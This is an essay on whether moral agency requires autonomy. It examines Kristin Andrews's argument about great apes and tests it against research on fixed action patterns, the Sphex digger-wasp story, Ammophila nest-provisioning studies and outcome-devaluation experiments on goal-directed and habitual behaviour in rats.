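# Autonomy as a condition of moral agency: how to tell flexible, self-directed action from fixed behaviour

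## Why moral agency is thought to require autonomy

A moral agent is a being that can be morally responsible for what it does, so others can fittingly praise or blame it. Healthy adult humans are the standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), almost all Western philosophers have assumed that no other animal qualifies. One common reason for this assumption is the view that moral agency requires autonomy, or self-government. On this view, a moral agent must act on its own motives, and other animals supposedly do not.

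When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks. A reed warbler returns to its nest and pushes an insect into a chick's open mouth. A woman hurrying to a train sees a stranger fall on the ice, hesitates, and decides to miss the train and help. The kick is a reflex, a simple automatic response to a stimulus, and nobody would praise the patient for it, but the woman deserves some credit for helping.

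The warbler is harder to classify. Hungrier nestlings beg more intensely, and begging can stimulate parents to feed, though *Parental influence on begging call structure in zebra finches (Taeniopygia guttata)* (2015) notes that the link is less regular than simple models predict. So the feeding responds, at least roughly, to what the chicks need. But cuckoos exploit this. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) cites a finding by Davies and colleagues that the calls of one cuckoo chick stimulate its reed warbler foster parents as much as a whole brood of their own would. A swindler lying on the ice could fool the woman too, and she would not be acting on reflex, so the warbler's mistake does not show that the sound alone drives the feeding.

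### Agents, patients and responsibility

An agent is a being with the capacity to act, which on most views requires little. A cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*). Donald Davidson required much more. He held that intentional action requires beliefs, that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and that animals lack this concept. If he is right, apes are not agents, whether or not they are autonomous. Helen Steward replies that people learn to see others as agents before they learn to attribute beliefs to them, which suggests that the basic idea of an agent is less demanding than Davidson's. The debate about animal autonomy mostly assumes some such weaker idea.

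Definitions of "moral agent" vary more. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, compares several and finds that they use different features, such as having obligations, being open to blame and acting competently in moral matters, and that an agent can have some of these without the others. One of the definitions, from Gary Watson, includes autonomy, which makes the claim that moral agency requires autonomy true by stipulation. Defining a moral agent by responsibility, as above, leaves the claim open to argument.

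People disagree even about familiar cases, such as young children. Semler counts toddlers as agents but not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher at York University in Canada, thinks young children are already moral agents, though limited ones who are not accountable for everything they do.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, calls such a being a "recipient". He observes that utilitarians, who think all sentient beings are owed consideration, must accept that some recipients are not agents. A newborn baby, for example, is clearly a recipient but not an agent. Whether apes are autonomous therefore does not settle how people may treat them.

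Moral responsibility requires more than causal responsibility. A person is causally responsible for any outcome they cause, so a small child who knocks over a lamp is causally responsible for the broken bulb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody could have expected. The person caused the explosion, but blame seems inappropriate.

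Acting for a reason means doing something because of a consideration that counts in its favour. Philosophers call such a consideration a normative reason, and they call whatever actually guides the agent a motivating reason (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). The stranger's fall is a normative reason for the woman to stop. If it is also what moves her, she acts for that reason. If she stops only because her employer is watching, she does the right thing for a different reason. The warbler is a harder case. The chicks' hunger counts in favour of feeding them, and it also causes the parent to feed them, through their begging. Whether the parent feeds them *for that reason* depends on whether an agent has to recognise a consideration as a reason to act for it, and accounts differ on this.

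### From free action to self-government

The case for an autonomy requirement starts from ordinary excuses. If someone shoves a man into a shelf of glasses, the man's body breaks them, but nobody blames him. Moritz Schlick generalised the point in 1930, arguing that people are unfree when something external hinders them, such as chains or a threat at gunpoint. Freedom of action, in this sense, is the ability to do as one chooses without such hindrance.

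Being free to do what one chooses does not seem to be enough for responsibility. A person whose desires come from brainwashing may do what he chooses without anyone stopping him, and one can still doubt that he is responsible. The same is true of a person with an overwhelming compulsion. Perhaps he would have acted differently if he had chosen to, but the compulsion leaves him no real chance of choosing differently. In both cases the problem is the motive behind the action. If the person does not control that motive, blaming him seems like blaming the wrong person, or blaming someone for something that merely happened inside him.

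These people seem to lack personal autonomy. In *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), John Christman says that freedom concerns the ability to act, whereas autonomy concerns whether the desires and values that move one to act are independent and authentic. A prisoner can have very little freedom of action and still keep convictions that are entirely her own. Autonomy can also vary within one life. Christman gives the example of an addicted smoker who governs himself in general but cannot control his smoking.

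Moral autonomy, a narrower and more demanding idea that comes from Immanuel Kant, is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. For Kant, a moral agent tests the principles behind her actions by asking whether every rational being could will them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in this sense she is a lawgiver in a community of lawgivers.

The meaning of the claim that moral agency requires autonomy depends on the sense of "autonomy". If it means moral autonomy, a Kantian can accept the claim almost without argument, and any animal that cannot think about universal laws is not a moral agent. If it means freedom of action, a wild warbler would no longer meet the condition once caged, which has nothing to do with morality. The interesting version concerns personal autonomy, and it states only a necessary condition. A person can govern herself without being able to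 tell right from wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), and such a person might do wrong without being to blame for it.

Accounts of personal autonomy usually combine competency conditions, which require abilities such as reasoning and self-control, with authenticity conditions, which require that the agent's motives be her own. Christman limits how demanding both can be by distinguishing an ideal of autonomy that few people ever reach from basic autonomy, the status that goes with being responsible and able to speak for oneself, which has to cover most adults. Beauchamp and Wobber (2014), in *Autonomy in chimpanzees*, apply a similar test and reject any theory on which deciding what to eat, or working out how to repair a damaged house, fails to count as autonomous. This constraint is reasonable, and it helps the case for animal autonomy,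 because weakening the requirements to include ordinary, unreflective people makes it harder to explain why chimpanzees don't meet them.

### Andrews's argument

Andrews (2013) takes up the question for the great apes in *Ape Autonomy?*. She starts from the problem that moral theories disagree about what morality demands, and therefore about who can meet those demands. For example, a psychopath without empathy may not count as a moral agent on a theory descended from David Hume, which bases morality on feeling, but may count as one on a Kantian theory if his reasoning is intact. Andrews therefore looks for a minimal requirement that most theories share. Her argument also uses the term "fixed action pattern" from the study of animal behaviour, which means a stereotyped, species-typical sequence of movements that a stimulus triggers and that then runs largely without correction.

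1. Even a minimal moral agent must purposefully change things in her surroundings, and this requires that she be autonomous and that she understand the consequences of her actions.
2. An autonomous being is one whose guiding desires and traits are "not simply imposed externally" but belong to its authentic self. (Andrews takes this definition from Christman.)
3. If fixed action patterns wholly control an animal, so that stimuli determine every sequence of its behaviour, then external forces control the animal and it is not autonomous.
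4. So an animal of that kind is not a moral agent.
5. An animal might be autonomous if its behaviour is flexible and results from internal cognitive processes, instead of from reflex or from association with stimuli.
6. Whether it *is* autonomous then depends on whether those processes are of the right sort.

The exclusion in step 4 follows from the earlier steps, but it covers very little because it applies only to an animal whose behaviour is entirely rigid. One rigid routine does not disqualify a bird any more than a knee-jerk reflex disqualifies a person. The "might" in step 5 is necessary because, although entirely rigid behaviour rules out autonomy, it does not follow that flexible behaviour establishes it.

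### Three contrasts that come apart

Andrews's description of the wholly rigid animal combines three contrasts: internal versus external causes, flexible versus rigid behaviour, and motives that are one's own versus motives imposed by something else. The example is probably so convincing because the imagined animal lacks autonomy on all three, whereas in other cases behaviour is autonomous on some and not on others.

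A robber points a gun at a shopkeeper and tells him to empty the till. The control comes from outside, but the shopkeeper's behaviour is still flexible, since he can stall, hand over the small notes first or watch for a chance to reach the alarm. Beauchamp and Wobber say that coercion takes away a victim's autonomy by controlling him, even though he may still choose to comply. They also count some internal states, such as uncontrollable rage, as controlling influences, so a cause inside the agent can take control away too.

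This is a problem for the word "external" in step 3. The nerves and muscles that produce a fixed action pattern are inside the animal, just as the pathway of the knee jerk is inside the patient. The stimulus comes from outside, but stimuli also prompt even thoughtful human acts, and the woman would not have stopped if she had not seen the stranger fall. Andrews presumably means that the stimulus *determines* the response. If so, "external control" is another description of rigidity and gives no separate reason to deny autonomy.

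An addict who wants to be rid of her addiction has a craving that is physically internal to her, yet on many accounts it is not her own, because she repudiates it even as it moves her. Philosophers find it hard to say what makes such a motive "external" to her, since she is both the person who should govern and the person who needs governing. The case also counts against treating having reasons for one's actions, being an intentional agent and being autonomous as a single requirement, as Andrews's paper does. The addict buys the drug intentionally and for a reason, to end the craving, but she does not govern the desire that gives her that reason.

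A person can act flexibly in pursuit of an aim that is not his own. A recruit whom a sect has indoctrinated since childhood plans, improvises and changes tactics as flexibly as anyone, but other people instilled his aim in a way that left him unable to question it. On accounts that tie autonomy to the capacity to evaluate one's own motives, his indoctrinators govern him. Whether someone can behave rigidly and still be autonomous is more disputed. An addict who cannot resist her craving, and has no objection to it, behaves rigidly in this one respect. On coherentist accounts, a motive is the agent's own if it fits with her point of view on what she is doing, so the addict is still autonomous. She may not be on accounts that require an agent to be responsive to reasons.

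The distinction between pursuing goals flexibly and having goals of one's own matters most for animals. An experimenter who shows that an ape adjusts how it pursues a goal when circumstances change has shown something about the ape's competence. Whether the goal is the ape's own is a separate question, and it is not obvious what evidence would help answer it.

### The objection Andrews wants to remove

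Christine Korsgaard's well-known answer to the question in step 6 is that the right sort of process must include reflection on one's own grounds for acting. Andrews reads this as a demand for a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to oneself and others. This leads to the objection that apes are not moral agents, because they may well lack a theory of mind and therefore autonomy. Andrews regards the evidence on whether apes have a theory of mind as inconclusive, and argues instead that neither of the two requirements in step 1 calls for one.

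She proposes that other abilities can serve the same purpose as autonomy. These abilities come in degrees and include telling intentional from unintentional actions, learning from others, holding back from an action and regulating one's emotions.

The worry about understanding consequences is that nobody can foresee how an action will affect others without attributing beliefs to them. Andrews answers that people seldom predict one another that way. They rely on what they know of a person's character, mood and past behaviour, and consider beliefs mainly when they need to explain odd behaviour. But noticing that behaviour is odd requires some grasp of what is normal in the group, so a sense of norms should come before a theory of mind and could exist without one. An animal with only a sense of norms could know its group's rules, want to follow them and control itself to follow them better.

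Andrews leaves the question of whether this would make it a moral agent to the rival moral theories. She says she has not shown that great apes should count as moral agents, only that their supposed lack of one particular capacity is not a good enough reason to deny it. A critic could still name some other capacity that apes lack, and she expects this because philosophers agree so little on what moral agency requires.

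## Fixed action patterns and how fixed they are

Andrews's argument excludes an animal from moral agency if fixed action patterns control all of its behaviour. How many animals this rules out, if any, depends on what these patterns are like and how much of an animal's behaviour they account for. The term comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, which Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen helped to found in the 1930s. Their best-known example is the way a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back into its nest.

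### The greylag goose and her egg

Greylag geese nest on the ground, and an egg sometimes rolls out of the nest. Lorenz and Tinbergen (1938), in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose*, described how a brooding goose gets it back:

1. She sees the egg lying outside the nest and stretches her neck towards it. The sight of the egg is the stimulus that releases the movement, and other rounded objects can release it too.
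2. She reaches over the egg and puts the underside of her bill against its far side.
3. She draws her bill back towards her chest, which rolls the egg towards the nest.
4. Because an egg rolls unevenly, it keeps veering off to one side. The goose makes small sideways movements with her bill that keep it on course.

If someone takes the egg away after the goose has begun to pull it, she still draws her bill all the way back to the nest. But the sideways movements stop, and the bill travels in a straight line.

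Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that egg-rolling has two components. The pull towards the chest is fixed and, once started, runs to its end. The balancing is a taxis, a movement steered by current stimuli, in this case the feel of the egg against the bill. So even the textbook example of a fixed action pattern is partly flexible.

Ethologists used several criteria to pick out fixed action patterns. Most of them appear in a definition by Reznikova (2023), in *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour*:

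- The movements are stereotyped and come in a set order.
- They are typical of the species. Ethologists have found such patterns almost as useful as anatomy for telling species apart.
- The animal does not have to learn them.
- An external stimulus triggers them.
- The animal's motivation affects whether the stimulus works. A goose retrieves eggs when she is nesting, not all year round.
- Feedback has relatively little effect on the movements once they are under way.

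The list separates fixed action patterns from reflexes such as the knee jerk, which is much simpler and depends far less on motivation. Lorenz, however, thought the resemblance was close. In *The Companion in the Bird's World*, he wrote that stimuli release innate movements much as they release reflexes, and that these movements are not adapted to any goal of the animal's.

### Doubts about the word "fixed"

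In 1974 the ethologist Wolfgang Schleidt asked in the title of a paper how fixed a fixed action pattern is. No animal performs a movement exactly the same way twice, so researchers need to measure how much it varies. George Barlow proposed the term "modal action pattern" instead, after the mode, which is the most common value in a set of measurements. A modal action pattern has a recognisable typical form around which individual performances vary.

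Jack Hailman's work on gull chicks raised doubts about another criterion, that the pattern is unlearned. A newly hatched chick pecks at its parent's bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Hailman found that experience shapes the pecking and that the chicks' aim improves with practice, although the behaviour starts so soon after hatching that it looks purely instinctive. Reznikova concludes from his work that learning contributes to many behaviours that are typical of a species.

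How fixed a behaviour looks also depends on how much of it one counts as a single unit. A falcon's hunt includes searching for prey, separating one bird from a flock, diving and catching it. The ethologist Oskar Heinroth treated the whole hunt as one instinctive unit. Lorenz later called only the final catch instinctive, which is presumably the least variable part. In *On growth and form of animal behavior*, Golani and Kafkafi (2025) reject dividing behaviour into separate units at all, because they think movement develops continuously.

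These revisions matter for Andrews's third step, which concerns an animal whose behaviour sequences are all fixed. If fixity comes in degrees, that animal is an extreme case, and it is doubtful that any bird or mammal is so completely fixed.

### What the goose's pull lacks

Andrews's phrase "external control" does not fit the goose well. The egg starts the pull, but the rest of the movement must come from the goose herself, because she carries on when the egg is gone. The balancing, however, needs constant stimulation from outside. If external control took autonomy away, the balancing would be the less autonomous component. This seems backwards, because the goose adjusts to what is happening through the balancing.

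The goose does not adjust its pull according to the result. Pulling normally brings the egg back, but if the egg is gone, the goose finishes the pull anyway. We would expect an animal that was pulling *in order to* get the egg back to stop or look for it. The fixed action pattern poses a problem for autonomy because the movement continues whether or not it is working, not because something outside the goose triggers it.

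Even the claim that the goose does not correct the pull is open to some doubt. An online demonstration called *Fixed Action Pattern* simulates the goose as a control system, which, like a thermostat, compares what it senses with a target and acts to reduce the difference. When the sensed quantity suddenly disappears, as the egg does, the simulated goose keeps moving, as the real one did. Similarly, a heating system might keep running if its temperature sensor broke and kept giving low readings. The simulation shows only that a goose who normally corrects her pull *could* behave like this. One could test whether she does correct it by leaving the egg under her bill, holding it back slightly, and seeing whether she pulls harder.

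It also matters when the correction comes. A dart player can't correct a dart that has left her hand, and the last part of her arm movement is probably too fast to adjust. Her throwing is still flexible, because she sees where the dart lands and aims the next one differently. Similarly, an animal might be unable to correct a movement halfway through but still learn from its failure. A famous experiment on wasps seems to show that at least one insect does not even learn from failure.

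### The Sphex story

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow and stocks it with paralysed crickets for her larvae to eat. When she brings a cricket home, she leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. If the experimenter moves it again, she repeats the same steps.

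Dean Wooldridge told the story this way in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). He wrote that the wasp once repeated the procedure forty times, and he compared her behaviour to a set of subroutines stored in a computer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the passage in a 1973 paper on mechanism and responsibility. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the passage again in *Elbow Room* (1984) to express the worry about free will that human beings may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

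The story suits arguments about autonomy because the wasp looks like a careful mother who inspects the nest before putting food in it, but a small intervention seems to show that she has no idea what the inspection is for. Her failure seems worse than the goose's because she has forty chances to try something else.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origins and found it misleading. Wooldridge, an engineer, did not say where he got the story. Keijzer found it in one of the general references in Wooldridge's book, *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which attributes the experiment to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the result in 1879. The same paragraph adds that George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment with an American *Sphex*, and that after several repetitions this wasp did drag her prey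 straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, and most of his readers in cognitive science had no reason to look it up.

Fabre's own results were mixed as well. The wasp that was still repeating its routine when he gave up belonged to a colony in which every wasp he tested behaved the same way. In another colony of the same species some distance away, the first wasp he tested seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three repetitions and dragged it into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps that he could fool every time. Fabre decided, without explaining why, that the wasps that kept repeating the routine were normal and the others were an exception. This conclusion suited his view that God had created each species with unchanging instincts.

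The Peckhams were Darwinians who expected to find variation. They reported three days of trials with one *Sphex ichneumonea*, a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. She went back into the burrow four times on the first day, four on the second and seven on the third before she took the grasshopper straight in. This refutes the claim that the routine never varies, but it isn't good evidence that the wasp learned what was going on, because she got no quicker over the three days. Perhaps her tendency to go inside weakened temporarily with each repetition.

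### Later cricket tests

Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, tried the experiment around 1940 with *Ammophila*, a related genus that hunts caterpillars. His wasps repeated the visit up to twenty times but eventually took the caterpillar in. Walter Teschner confirmed the figure of twenty in 1959. In another *Ammophila* species, he found that the wasps stopped after three or four repetitions at most.

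Teschner also noticed, as earlier observers had not, that some wasps use the visit to turn round. They enter the burrow head first, turn inside, come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp has to learn a new movement, turning at the entrance. Fabre's reports do not make clear whether his wasps turned round inside the burrow.

One of Teschner's wasps was nesting on a steep sandy slope, where caterpillars tend to slide away even when no experimenter moves them. Six times she hauled hers up to the entrance and failed to grab it quickly enough as she turned. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned. Although this was observed only once, in one wasp, it is better evidence of correction than merely dropping the visit, since she replaced a failing method with one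 that worked.

Jane Brockmann published the most systematic version in 1985. She tested 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species. While a wasp was inside, Brockmann moved the prey to one of 15 places, two to eight centimetres from the entrance in four directions, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times. Ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in from one of the new places. Five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested 14 wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five stopped repeating it.

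Both sides can cite Brockmann's numbers, because the twelve persistent wasps might have gone on forever, or they might have stopped at the sixteenth try or the twentieth, as Baerends's wasps did. At the end of the series, Brockmann put the prey back where the wasp herself had left it, and every wasp then drew it in. The loop therefore depends on the prey's position, although many of the wasps always responded to it in the same way.

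Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey that a wasp pulls in carelessly can get stuck. Parasites are another possible reason to check again. This makes the wasp look less foolish, but it does not make her more autonomous. An adaptive explanation accounts for why natural selection favoured wasps that reposition their prey and go back inside. It does not show that any wasp repositions her prey *because* it might get stuck, in the way that a person folds an umbrella because it won't fit through the door.

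Keijzer concludes that no biologist who studied the question in the last hundred years would call wasp behaviour completely fixed or completely variable. One of his suggestions for why the story survived so much contrary evidence draws on research into how people perceive agency. In a study by Barrett and Johnson, shapes that normally looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. Similarly, the wasp may stop seeming like an agent because the *Sphex* story puts her under an experimenter's control.

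If Keijzer is right, we have reason to doubt the intuition behind Andrews's third step. A clever enough manipulator can control flexible animals too, including humans. Someone who can make a wasp repeat herself has found a weakness in her behaviour, but hasn't shown how much of her behaviour is like that.

### Keeping track of nine nests

Most *Ammophila* wasps stock a nest in one stretch and usually finish before the egg hatches. According to Rosenheim (2025), researchers have found only a handful of species that come back to feed the larva as it grows. These mothers have a harder job because they look after several nests at once, with larvae of different ages.

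In *Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild*, Jeremy Field and colleagues (2025) studied a population on heathland in Surrey, England. A mother digs a burrow, puts in one paralysed caterpillar, lays an egg on it and covers the entrance. She starts other nests or feeds other larvae for two to seven days, then returns to check whether the first larva is alive. If it is, she brings up to eight more caterpillars and seals the nest for good. Field's team found that a mother can remember the locations of up to nine nests at once, in bare sand where hundreds of other females may be nesting. The University of Exeter reports that only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. ZME Science reports that swapping the plugs that closed the nests did not mislead the mothers, so they were apparently not using the plugs to recognise their own nests.

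Mothers feed their offspring in order of age, which reduces the risk that one of them starves. When a larva dies, the mother lays a new egg in its nest and moves that nest to the end of the feeding order. She makes more mistakes when she has more offspring to choose between, or when a death has changed the order. One would expect such errors if she relies on a limited memory, but they would be harder to explain if she visited the nests in a set sequence.

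The researchers also swapped caterpillars while mothers were preparing their burrows, so that some larvae started with a larger meal. The mothers waited longer before bringing those larvae more food, and used the time to start new offspring. Field's team found that the mothers based this delay on inspecting the larva again, not on remembering the first caterpillar, although Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* reports that mothers remember how much food each larva received. The mothers relied on memory when opening a nest would expose the larva to parasites, and inspected again when the risk was lower.

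A mother wasp seems to decide what to do when she inspects her nest. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to *Ammophila pubescens* wasps at different stages of nesting. At the start of an inspection visit, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. Just after the inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. Oi and colleagues infer that acceptance depends on what the wasp learns inside the nest.

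The before-and-after comparison does not quite establish this, because a wasp with a fixed sequence of "inspect, then accept food" would do the same thing whatever she found. The test is to vary the contents of the nest, as Baerends had done in his study of *Ammophila*. He changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, and the mothers adjusted how much they brought. Rosenheim (2021), in *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment*, found that *Ammophila dysmica* mothers also invest less in a nest when they detect parasites, even though they provide only one or two caterpillars.

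### Flexible behaviour from a built-in program

On this evidence, Andrews's third step does not exclude even a wasp. An *Ammophila* mother's next action depends on where she dug last week and which of her larvae is oldest, as well as on the stimuli in front of her. The exclusion was already narrow, and if it doesn't cover these wasps, it may cover very few animals with a brain. Hardly anyone would infer that wasps are candidates for praise and blame, so this kind of flexibility is too common to lend much support to the claim that an animal is autonomous.

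Behaviour that adjusts to circumstances can also come from a rigid program. Livnat (2017), in *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context*, drew Baerends's account of the wasp *Ammophila* as a flowchart, which he describes as innate apart from what the wasp learns about local landmarks. She does one thing if the larva is small and another if it has run out of food, but she doesn't have to work out what these branches are for.

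Baerends found that once a mother had inspected a nest and settled how much food to bring, she did not correct her behaviour again for hours. If the larva and its food were removed after the inspection, she went on delivering caterpillars to a nest with no larva in it, much as the goose went on pulling with no egg under her bill. These experiments do not show whether her action is goal-directed, that is, whether she is trying to keep her larvae alive or only carrying out steps that usually have this effect, because none of them varied how much she wanted the outcome.

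Other animals combine fixed and flexible elements in one piece of behaviour. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* describes a frog, *Allobates femoralis*, that carries tadpoles on its back to pools of water. Tadpoles on its back are enough to start the whole sequence of setting off, inspecting pools, dropping the tadpoles and returning home. The sequence is stereotyped, but the frog has to remember where the pools are to carry it out, so the behaviour as a whole can't be classed as simply fixed or flexible.

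One failure also doesn't reveal how an animal behaves in general. Digger wasps sometimes replace the eggs in each other's nests with their own, and *Crozier's Effect and the Acceptance of Intraspecific Brood Parasites* (Field, Accleton and Foster, 2018) found that the mothers often raise the stranger's offspring. The same study found that rejecting eggs wastes more of a mother's investment than accepting them does, so a tendency to accept may serve her better than a retelling as another *Sphex* story would suggest.

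Baerends's wasps are the clearest case, because the same species shows both rigid and flexible behaviour. When Baerends kept moving the caterpillar, the wasps went back into the burrow as many as twenty times. They could also inspect several nests, remember the state of each one until the next day, and bring each larva the amount of food it needed. Someone who had seen only the first experiment would have wrongly concluded that all their behaviour was fixed.

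## Which kinds of flexibility show that an action has a goal

Baerends's wasps were flexible in one way and inflexible in another, and "flexible" can mean at least four things:

- Behaviour can vary with the stimulus. A sunflower turns towards the light, and a thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools.
- Behaviour can change through reinforcement, which means that an animal does something more often after it has led to a reward. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more.
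- An animal can reach the same end by new means, as Teschner's wasp did when she changed her grip on a sliding caterpillar.
- Behaviour can track what it will achieve. A woman on her way to a bakery turns back when she hears that it has closed, or when she loses her appetite for bread, although no wasted trip has taught her to.

An action is goal-directed only if it depends on what the agent expects it to bring about and on how much the agent now wants that outcome. The sunflower expects nothing, and the rat may press the lever only because seeing it has come to trigger pressing.

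Reaching an old end by new means is harder to interpret. Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett looks for a goal that unifies more varied behaviour. If an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, its movements may share no physical feature that sets them apart from the rest of its behaviour. Saying that it wants food then identifies a pattern that a description of its nerves and muscles would miss. Such variety is a reasonable sign of a goal, but an animal with ten separate food-getting routines, each set off by its own stimulus, would also get food in ten ways, and it might carry on with all ten after it had become sick of the food.

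### A belief and a desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding when an animal's action is intentional, meaning that a belief and a desire together explain it. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls them the belief criterion and the desire criterion. The belief criterion requires the animal to show that it knows what the act brings about, so it should change its behaviour if the act stops causing the outcome. The desire criterion requires it to show that it wants the outcome, so it should also change its behaviour if the outcome loses its value. Neither requires the animal to have the concept of a belief, which Davidson thought necessary.

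An experimenter needs both because behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants (Bennett, 1991, *How to read minds in behavior*). A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its food has become disgusting may not connect the lever with the food, or it may not find the food as disgusting as the experimenter supposes.

Psychologists measure how far an act causes an outcome by comparing two probabilities:

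$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})$$

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues trained students to press keys for coins. Pressing earned a coin with a probability of 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing, so the difference between the two probabilities (ΔP) was 0.6. In the test, the students still had a 0.6 chance of a coin when they pressed, but a 0.9 chance when they did not. ΔP was now −0.3, and each press lowered their expected earnings. In the first experiment, the average rate fell from about 0.9 presses a second to just under 0.4.

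In an omission schedule, the act prevents the outcome. Hershberger arranged something close to this for chicks. They lost access to a food bowl when they approached it, but they approached it anyway. Heyes and Dickinson took this kind of persistence as evidence that an animal does not believe approaching gets it food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain that belief.

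Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with the record of a single pigeon. The pigeon had started pecking at a small visual stimulus that always came before food. The experimenters then withheld the food on any trial in which it pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped, but food then followed the stimulus again, so it went back to pecking and lost the food again. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials.

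Allen and Bekoff's reply doesn't work for the pigeon. If the pigeon had pecked in order to get food, food that arrived without pecking would have been no reason to peck more, yet such food restarted the pecking. The pigeon's behaviour changed with experience, but it depended on the pairing of the stimulus with food, not on the effect of pecking.

Allen and Bekoff also wanted experimenters to take more account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural way of life. Heyes and Dickinson thought this was risky because evolution fits behaviour to the circumstances in which a species normally lives, so even behaviour that isn't based on a belief will look rational there. To test whether it is based on a belief, the experimenter has to create a situation in which the act no longer has its usual result.

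### The outcome devaluation test

The standard test of the desire criterion has three steps. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food. Then, with the lever out of reach, she makes the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting it with a drug that causes nausea after it eats. Finally, she returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses without delivering any food.

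At this point the rat has never pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. If it presses less than it otherwise would, it seems to be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now unpleasant. The experimenter withholds the food because getting it after the first few presses could weaken the pressing directly, even in a rat with no idea what the lever produced.

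Any rat presses a lever less when pressing stops producing food, so an experimenter who withholds food needs a comparison. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave each rat two foods, one for pressing the lever and one that arrived whatever the rat did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. Because each group had an aversion to one of the foods, a general reluctance to eat would have affected both equally. But the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

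This happened in both experiments. In one, the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in the other, the foods alternated within each session. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were similarly strong.

Andrews's fifth step requires internal cognitive processes. The rats' lever-pressing is much better evidence of these than the wasps' scheduling, because the experimenters changed how much the rats wanted the outcome. But if rats meet the requirement, goal-directed action cannot be what distinguishes moral agents from other animals, although a moral agent may well need it.

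### From action to habit

Adams soon found that rats do not always pass this test. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes his 1982 study, in which he let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500 before he devalued the food. The rats that had earned 100 rewards then pressed less, but those that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Pressing had become a habit for the 500-reward group, meaning a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

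Psychologists sometimes call such a habit "autonomous", meaning that it no longer depends on the value of its outcome. This is nearly the opposite of what philosophers mean by autonomy.

Extensive practice does not always produce a habit. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave two groups of rats extensive training. One group had two levers available at the same time, each producing a different food. The other group had one lever that produced one food, and received the second food without having to press for it. The groups got similar amounts of each food, so experience of two foods alone could not explain any difference between them. Only the rats with a choice still pressed less for a food after it was devalued. Klossek and colleagues later found a similar effect of choice in young children.

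One explanation, which *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) calls the correlation view, is that a practised rat with one lever gets little evidence that pressing matters. It settles into a steady rate and seldom stops for long enough to find out that no pressing means no food. A rat that moves between two levers keeps getting this evidence, because it stops pressing one lever whenever it goes to the other.

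Even a choice between two actions can be habitual. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats worked two levers while signals showed which one would deliver food, and their choices became insensitive to devaluation. Hu and colleagues gave rats 15 sessions on two alternating levers. Rats that could earn food every 15 seconds on average formed habits, while rats that ended up on a 90-second schedule remained sensitive to devaluation. Rats on the 15-second schedule also remained sensitive when the researchers gave them fewer rewards.

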